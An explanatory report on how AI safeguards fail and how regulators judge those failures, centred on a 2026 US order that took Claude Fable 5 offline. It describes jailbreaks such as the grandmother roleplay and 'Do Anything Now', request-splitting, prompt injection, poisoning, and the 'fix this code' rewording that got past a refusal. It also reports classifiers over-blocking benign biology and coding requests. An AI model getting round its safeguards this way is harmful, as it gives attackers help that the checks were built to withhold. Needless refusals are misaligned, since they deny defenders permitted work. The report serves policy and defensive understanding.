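# How regulators understand robustness failures in AI models, and how researchers explain them

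## What robustness failures are and who has to judge them

Robustness is how well an AI model and its safeguards keep working as intended under attack, error or changed conditions. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limiting who gets access. A robustness failure occurs when the model or a safeguard stops working because someone attacks it or because it encounters a situation its makers did not prepare it for.

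Computer scientists were studying robustness failures well before chatbots existed. Officials took up many of them later, sometimes in a hurry. In June 2026, for example, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after researchers reported a way around its safeguards. Anyone who has to judge such a case needs to know how the safeguards work and what their test figures mean.

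### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model is a large language model, software that learns patterns from a vast body of text and then writes replies one small piece at a time. The first round of training gives it general abilities, including knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Later the developer trains it to refuse requests the developer considers dangerous, which makes the harmful knowledge harder to reach but usually leaves it in place. Developers can also try to remove the knowledge by cleaning the training text or by making a finished model "unlearn" a subject. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that cleaning may leave a model worse at other tasks, including detecting harmful content, and that attackers have extracted supposedly unlearned material. Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is the standard list of attacks from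 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Models trained to refuse dangerous requests still answer some of them, so developers add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one design. The developer writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules for what content to allow and what to block. Language models then produce many example conversations that follow or break those rules, and the classifiers learn from these examples. In the original design, one classifier read the user's request and another read the model's answer while the model was writing it.

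Each of the two classifiers checked only half of the conversation, and attackers exploited that. They split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or had the model answer in code words that looked innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a classifier that checks the answer together with the question. It took about 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so the researchers put a check that needs less compute in front of it. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity while it writes. The probe can flag exchanges too readily because a stronger classifier then checks them without the user noticing. In a trial on live traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, against 0.38% for the 2025 version.

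Products differ in what they do after a classifier blocks a request. Fable 5, for example, passes the request to a less capable model. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact as further layers of protection. Engineers call this use of several imperfect safeguards defence in depth. It works best when the layers miss different things, but Vassilev and colleagues note that a classifier may well fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

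### Five kinds of failure

The oldest kind of robustness failure in the research literature is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered so that a model processes it incorrectly. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) describes a picture of an orange that a model labels a banana after a few pixels are changed in a way that is hard for a person to see. NIST gives a dangerous example of the same weakness, in which stray markings on a road steer a driverless car towards oncoming traffic.

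In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a prompt so that the model gives help its safeguards should have blocked. In a well-known early case, users asked the chatbot to play a grandmother telling a story that contained the forbidden recipe.

In prompt injection, by contrast, the user is often the victim. Somebody else plants an instruction in material that the model will read on the user's behalf. For example, a person asks an assistant to summarise their email, one message contains an instruction to forward private mail to a stranger, and the assistant follows it. NIST's taxonomy also includes "direct" prompt injection, which the user carries out, but "prompt injection" alone usually means the third-party attack.

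Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An attacker who controls part of the training text can plant passages that make the finished model fail in response to a chosen trigger, for instance by giving a false summary whenever a particular name comes up. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks practical because poisoning a relatively small share of the data can be enough.

Some failures happen without an attacker. For example, a person in distress may talk to a chatbot about self-harm, without trying to trick it, and the chatbot fails to discourage them. *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for the US Congress, counts this among the harms of generative AI. The NIST taxonomy leaves out such flaws because its subject is attacks. That limit makes sense for a catalogue of attacks, but it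 suits a regulator poorly because the injured person may not care whether anyone intended the harm.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few prohibited behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing for policymakers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a block of text from ChatGPT's early days that users could attach to almost any question, whether about hacking, weapons or sex. Cunningham and colleagues use "universal" in a more limited sense, for a technique that consistently works on a majority of the test questions in one domain, which in their study was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An official who hears that a jailbreak is "universal"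 should therefore ask which requests it covers.

A jailbreak that gets a model to answer can also make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two jailbreaks, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Both attacks damaged the skill an attacker would want, but the gap between the two results suggests that a better attack could preserve more of that skill.

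A classifier in effect gives every request a score and blocks those above a certain line, which researchers call the decision boundary. It can let a harmful request through, which is a false negative, or block a harmless one, which is a false positive. No line perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, because they can look alike. A request to find the weak spot in a piece of software reads the same whether it comes from the company's security staff or from an attacker. The difference lies in who is asking and with what permission, which the text may not reveal.

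Developers who worry more about missing an attack than about annoying customers therefore block more requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. A weak jailbreak may get answers only to requests within this margin, where the answers carry little danger, and Anthropic classes such cases as minor.

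Safeguards can make a model much less useful. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a test of graduate-level science questions before its safeguards interfered and 56% after. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. It later rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt benign uses, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), diversions of biology questions to the weaker model then fell by about 85% in the company's own tests. With a given classifier, wider blocking stops more harmless requests, but a better classifier can improve both safety and usefulness, as the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% also indicates. A newer model doesn't always improve on both. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused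 malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused harmless requests more often.

### Why no current model is fully secure

For current models, the claim rests mainly on experience. GAO told Congress in December 2025 that no generative AI system in use was immune to misuse, and Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

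Much of this comes from how models learn. A model infers its boundary from examples, and no set of examples covers everything people might type. Refusal training is also narrower than general training, so a model may understand a request in a rare language or an odd format but have seen few refusals in that form. Prompt injection also happens because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel, as text, and has no sure way to tell them apart.

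Vassilev and colleagues cite a mathematical finding that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, prompts exist that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to such prompts. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of NIST has since proved a broader limit by extending a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent system with a finite set of rules that can express arithmetic leaves some truths it cannot prove. One can add a rule to cover the gap, but the enlarged system has a gap of its own. Vassilev treats the guardrails around an AI system as a finite set of such rules and concludes that no such set can withstand every adversarial prompt.

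The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but it provides no method for finding one or estimate of how long the search would take. A government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to leave on sale mainly needs to know how long that search would take. When NIST announced the proof in June 2026, Vassilev concluded from it that defenders should aim to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, by constantly searching for weaknesses, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

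There is good evidence that this kind of effort works. AI Frontiers reports that the first constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's automated tests. Human testers who attacked that generation found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. Tests of the classifier that reads question and answer together found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate, though a count of two makes the comparison uncertain. More than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (authorised attempts to break the system) produced no universal jailbreak of the final version.

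The gains can also be reversed. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, developed an automated technique in February 2026 that made jailbreaks easier to find again. And the gains apply mainly to models that stay on a company's own computers. Anyone who downloads an open model can study it undisturbed and remove its safeguards. AI Frontiers cites researchers who did this with Meta's Llama 2 for $200.

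### What an attack success rate tells

Most of these figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of attack attempts that get the prohibited result. A rate of 1% is less reassuring than it sounds because attackers can try again.

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out. One attempt fails with probability 0.99, and two in a row fail with probability 0.99 × 0.99. The chance that 200 in a row fail is 0.99^200, or about 0.13, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. In general, for *K* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Comparison requires valid measurement* to show that at least one of 392 attempts at 1% succeeds about 98% of the time.

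Real results are usually lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives prompt injection figures for one model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures for later models at 1 and 15 attempts. VentureBeat reports a run of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer screen without extra safeguards.

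| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Testers observed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% | Schneier |

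This is probably because the chance of success differs from one target to the next. Suppose half of all harmful requests succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never succeed. The average is still 1%, but 200 attempts at each request would succeed at least once for about 49% of requests, rather than the 87% expected if every request had a 1% chance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore estimates a separate success probability for each harmful request from a small number of attempts, and uses it to project the result of many.

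Assuming that attempts are independent also ignores how people react to earlier attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so the formula underestimates the attacker's chances. It can overestimate them if the company notices a hundred strange requests and closes the account.

A rate also depends on how the testers counted. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft re-examined a study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The study had allowed its own method 392 tries per request and the rival only one. The rate also depends on the judge, often another AI system, that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. In one of their examples, jailbreaks succeed half the time on each of two models, but a judge that is right in 80% of cases puts the rate at 60% for one model and 46%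 for the other because it makes different mistakes on each.

Even a measured success rate of zero does not rule out a successful attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack in 129 browser tests. If those were independent trials, an attack that works 2% of the time would still fail in all of them about one time in fourteen. The programmer Simon Willison, discussing an email assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts, still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because those failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail too (Willison, 2026).

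### Who has to judge

Researchers can measure all this without saying how much risk is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues decline to say because, they argue, the answer depends on the context and the use. The decision falls to people who mostly did not train as computer scientists. Legislators write the duties that developers must meet. Agencies test models, issue orders and enforce rules; in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does the testing. Auditors check whether a company or an agency did what it said it would. Courts usually get involved last, after someone has been harmed, and decide whether anyone breached a duty.

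All of them face the same four questions. The first is what failed. "The AI was jailbroken" is rarely enough of an answer, because trained refusals, a classifier and account monitoring may each have played a part, or there may have been no attacker at all. The second is how serious the failure was, which depends on what the attacker gained beyond what other available tools already allow, and on how many kinds of request the technique works on.

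Responsibility is harder to assign because different people are involved in each kind of failure. A jailbreaker sets out to misuse the model, but the victim of a prompt injection may only have asked for a summary of the day's email, and poisoned data may come from a stranger who never used the product. The developer is always involved, but it is hard to treat every breach as negligence when a perfect defence has been proven impossible.

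The last question is how to respond. CNAS lists options of increasing severity, which include blocking the one technique used, repairing the safeguards more broadly, checking users' identities, and cutting off public access. The stronger options also take the model away from people who were using it harmlessly, and officials may have to choose before anyone has settled how serious the failure was.

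## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The day before the order, officials had heard that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). The government lifted the order on 30 June.

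Reporters learned about the talks mostly from unnamed people on both sides, whose accounts conflict. In June, the public learned about Amazon's report only from people who had read it, mainly Anthropic and a security expert Anthropic had asked for an opinion.

### Before the release

Anthropic had released an earlier Mythos model in April but called it too dangerous for the general public. The model can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme gave the model first to 12 partners and then to about 40 more US software companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws.

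Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. The company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court. The Washington Post, whose account Herrera and Nolan summarise, reported a second dispute. The government had approved 111 organisations, many of them foreign, to receive Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency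 export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The government's policy on new models was then a week old. On 2 June the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, had directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early access (S&P Global, 2026). The order explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). That left officials with no agreed procedure for a model already on sale. Several sources told FOX Business that the government had warned Anthropic its next release would be the order's first test case.

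### The release and the calls that followed

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The same day, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On 10 June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking for mandatory outside testing of powerful models. He named Mythos as the "emblematic example" of the danger, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

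Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was meanwhile testing Fable 5, for reasons that are unclear. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. When the researchers found a way around the safeguards, Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and, according to Herrera and Nolan, also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from other companies.

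At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning. Their evidence is even harder to assess because Axios reports only that they called, while FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that they and Amazon found the workaround.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ most over the deadline. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a national security threat without describing it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official told Axios that there had been hours of talks, starting early that day, in which officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. FOX Business and Herrera and Nolan also place the 90 minutes before the formal order. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered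 the government crackdown* places them after the order, as the time Anthropic had to comply. The Decoder was drawing on Axios, which later updated its story, so the earlier timing is probably right. The 90 minutes would then have been Anthropic's last chance to avoid the order, and very little time to decide if the company really had no details.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could describe the same conversation if Amodei declined to withdraw the model and argued that the flaw was minor. An official also told FOX Business that Anthropic had put off its callers by saying Amodei was at a wellness retreat.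 The company's side denied there was any retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's report, carried in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

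A US official later told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter in effect meant taking the models down. According to the official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official's account is accurate, the nationality rule was meant to remove the models from the market altogether.

### What the Amazon researchers found

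The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first programme for paying outsiders to report flaws. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". Through several further steps, partly by hand, they turned its output into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

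Anthropic also reports that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how someone could exploit the flaw, which makes the finding sound more serious. Moussouris mentions only test scripts. The two descriptions may refer to the same thing, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

Officials considered Amazon's findings proof of a dangerous vulnerability. Politico reported that Amodei's arguments left them "unmoved" because they felt the findings were enough to raise national security concerns, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In its account of the officials' case, FOX Business went further, reporting that the workaround had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities.

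Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards as a whole. Anthropic made the same case publicly that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen the technique reveal a few minor, already known flaws, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It added that the government had at that point offered only verbal evidence.

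Moussouris rejected the word "bypass". She argued that security staff ask for this kind of help every day, and that a model that cannot give it is worse at defence. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the request can also help an attacker, because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Someone who asks only for repairs can therefore learn where the flaws are.

Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The safeguards did fail, because they blocked one wording of a request and allowed another that revealed much the same information. Defenders also routinely need that kind of information. Anthropic places the finding within its safety margin and so calls it minor. But its own diagram of the safeguards gives finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, which is one step closer to clearly harmful requests than the safety margin is. An official could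 have accepted Anthropic's scheme and still rated the failure as more serious than Anthropic did.

Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report. Anthropic chose her, but she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her review failed to reassure the administration. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat". That objection does not address her description of the tests.

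### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main technical defence was that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. It reported on 30 June that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested also produced the report's one demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

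Anthropic is the only source for these results. They are plausible, because Moussouris also thought that other US models had almost all of Fable 5's abilities or soon would. About 100 security professionals agreed in an open letter that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". According to Moussouris, they had not read Amazon's report, so they were judging from their general experience with AI tools.

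If the comparison is correct, the jailbreak in Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker almost no capability beyond what other available tools already allow. Taking Fable 5 offline would then not have stopped anyone from finding those particular flaws. US export controls could not take away the Chinese model.

Amazon's researchers used known flaws and planted ones, which weaker models can also find, so a security official could reasonably reply that a test every model passes cannot show which model is the most dangerous. Officials were worried about the abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. One told Axios that they did not treat other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. A security official would want to know whether the same rewording could get Fable 5 to find flaws that only Mythos can find.

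Testers could settle that by taking software with flaws that Mythos finds and Opus 4.8 misses, and giving Fable 5 the reworded request. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8, the technique would add little to what attackers already have. If it came close to Mythos, the officials would be right to worry, however harmless the original examples were. Anthropic's classifiers also check the model's answers, so a request that led towards a full attack might still trigger them.

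Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and Moussouris's description supports that for the tasks in the report. FOX Business claimed that the technique unlocked all of those abilities, which would settle the question if test results supported it, but the article mentions none. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed". It is unclear from the quote whether the tests came before or after the order, and Axios gives no results. On the public evidence, Anthropic showed that the demonstrated use required no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither side showed how well the technique would work on harder targets.

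### Whether one demonstration justified a recall

One successful bypass proves that a safeguard is imperfect. Officials should already have known that Fable 5's safeguards were imperfect, since Anthropic had said at launch that it did not expect the model to resist every jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass. No developer could meet that standard, and Anthropic was right that applying it across the industry would stop new releases.

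An administration official described a less sweeping rule to Axios, under which any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. That rule would affect few companies in June 2026, but more as others caught up. Moussouris expected many foreign and open models to catch up within months.

There is a serious case for acting on a single finding when the model is this capable. Amazon needed at most three days to find the technique, so others might have found it soon. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple to reassure them, but a simple jailbreak is easier to copy. On the severity scale that Anthropic later proposed, a jailbreak gets a higher rating if it is easier to use. A government can also reverse a pause, unlike the spread of an attack method to criminals.

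The pause also deprived security teams of a tool they were using to repair software, and Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals in the United Kingdom had been piloting the model. French politicians took the episode as a warning against depending on foreign technology. But the strongest reason to doubt the order is that its terms did not match the finding. It did not bar Americans from using Fable 5, though a US citizen could type "fix this code" as easily as anyone else. It also covered Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners and had fewer safeguards to begin with, so a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from those partners.

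Amazon's demonstration was a good reason to test Fable 5 urgently, and perhaps to pause it for a few days while the tests ran. The demonstration alone does not explain why the government also removed Mythos 5.

### Reported concerns about Chinese access

The inclusion of Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials were also worried about who was using it. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it got in or how the White House found out. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

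The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. In Nolan's summary, the group used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered, but Albergotti's article describes access to Mythos and doesn't connect it to that jailbreak. If an attacker had used Amazon's technique, that would have been evidence of real harm, but there is no good public evidence that anyone did.

The Washington Post's report about the South Korean firm and the NSA is consistent with what Albergotti's source said. If the NSA already wanted export controls before 9 June, Amazon's finding may have given officials an occasion to impose restrictions that some of them had wanted for other reasons. This is conjecture, and officials have given a different account. Sacks attributed the order to the jailbreak and to Amodei's refusal to fix it.

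### Why the word "narrow" did not persuade

Officials heard the distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks before they issued the order. According to the Politico account that Nolan relays, Amodei made the argument on several calls, and on one Bessent told him that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking later complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness". The source said "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. This suggests that the argument failed and that the source took it as a sign of carelessness, though the reasons are less certain.

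"Narrow" describes only a jailbreak's breadth, and an official deciding whether to act also needs to know how dangerous the unblocked requests are. A technique that only found new flaws in banking software would be narrow but could still be very damaging. Anthropic's statement of 12 June relied heavily on the absence of a universal jailbreak, and the company did not explain Fable 5's safety margin in detail until 30 June. Without that explanation, an official could easily assume that the model had refused the first request because the answer was dangerous, and that the second wording had extracted something dangerous.

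Anthropic's warnings may have made this worse. The company had spent two months telling governments that Mythos could do exceptional damage. If officials believed this, they had reason to take any hole in the safeguards seriously. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI research at Meta, blamed the episode on what he called Amodei's "fear mongering", but no official quoted in these accounts gives that as the reason for the order.

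Who was speaking may also have mattered. Amodei was defending a product his company had just launched, while Amazon stood to lose money if its warning hurt Anthropic. Sacks called the source of the warning a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government. He denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part, but a senior official told FOX Business that the contacts over Fable 5 had themselves created a lack of trust. Distrust fits the officials' recorded remarks better than the other explanations do, because the officials complain far more about Anthropic's attitude than about its definitions.

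### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Two days later the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. The US official who spoke to Axios said Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, and the NSA judged the company's changes inadequate, and it then made more changes.

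On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it at any time. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was not clear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

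The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Fable 5 now passes such requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic did not publish the test behind this figure with it. The figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it does not show how the classifier would handle a different rewording.

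Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. If the 99% figure is right, she underestimated how well a classifier could block the technique, but she was right that the fix would make the model less useful to defenders. In July she still argued that "trigger-happy guardrails" hurt defenders and leave more flaws unfixed.

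Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only public source for this finding. It seems to conflict with the official's account that CAISI had found the first changes inadequate, though testers can think highly of a set of safeguards and still reject a particular fix.

The company made four commitments to the government at the same time:

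- **Early access:** For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, government testers will get both the model and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- **Information:** Anthropic will notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them independently.
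- **Research:** It will set up teams for joint work on AI security and provide computing power for government tests.
- **Common standard:** It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Early access was not new, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But the first commitment explicitly covers the safeguards as well as the model, and the second would give officials their own copy of a repair to test. If both had been in place before June, CAISI might have been able to check Amazon's finding before Lutnick wrote his letter, provided officials were willing to wait long enough.

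### The legal basis

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, which normally restrict who may receive goods, software or technical knowledge. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions he cited.

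The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns exports for military intelligence use in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from all countries, including allies, and did not say what military intelligence use he feared. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

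Even if both provisions apply, the government has to show that using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends questions and receives answers, and never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

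The government could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The argument is weak, according to Harvard Law Review, because the same rules exempt finished software from deemed exports even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a different argument, that individual answers count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention their answers.

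Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". On 23 June, one customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. According to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, the company dropped the case after access returned, which left the legal question open.

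### What Congress asked and what officials disclosed

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Representative Sam Liccardo's office published, they asked which tests and red-team reports the order was based on and who had prepared them. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard. Other questions were about when officials first contacted Anthropic, whether they gave the company a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted.

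Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global, he said the order had not gone through a review by other departments and did not need one. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the body responsible for assessing models. S&P Global's account includes no test results.

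Members of both parties were critical. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

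Under the June executive order, the White House launched Gold Eagle in July, the clearinghouse Moussouris discussed, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The order also set an August deadline for a formal process to assess models' hacking abilities. OpenAI was affected before that process existed. In early July, its GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company held daily technical talks with the government.

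At the hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the June order. The order describes that path as voluntary, but a company that declines it now risks receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

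## Scales for rating the severity of a jailbreak

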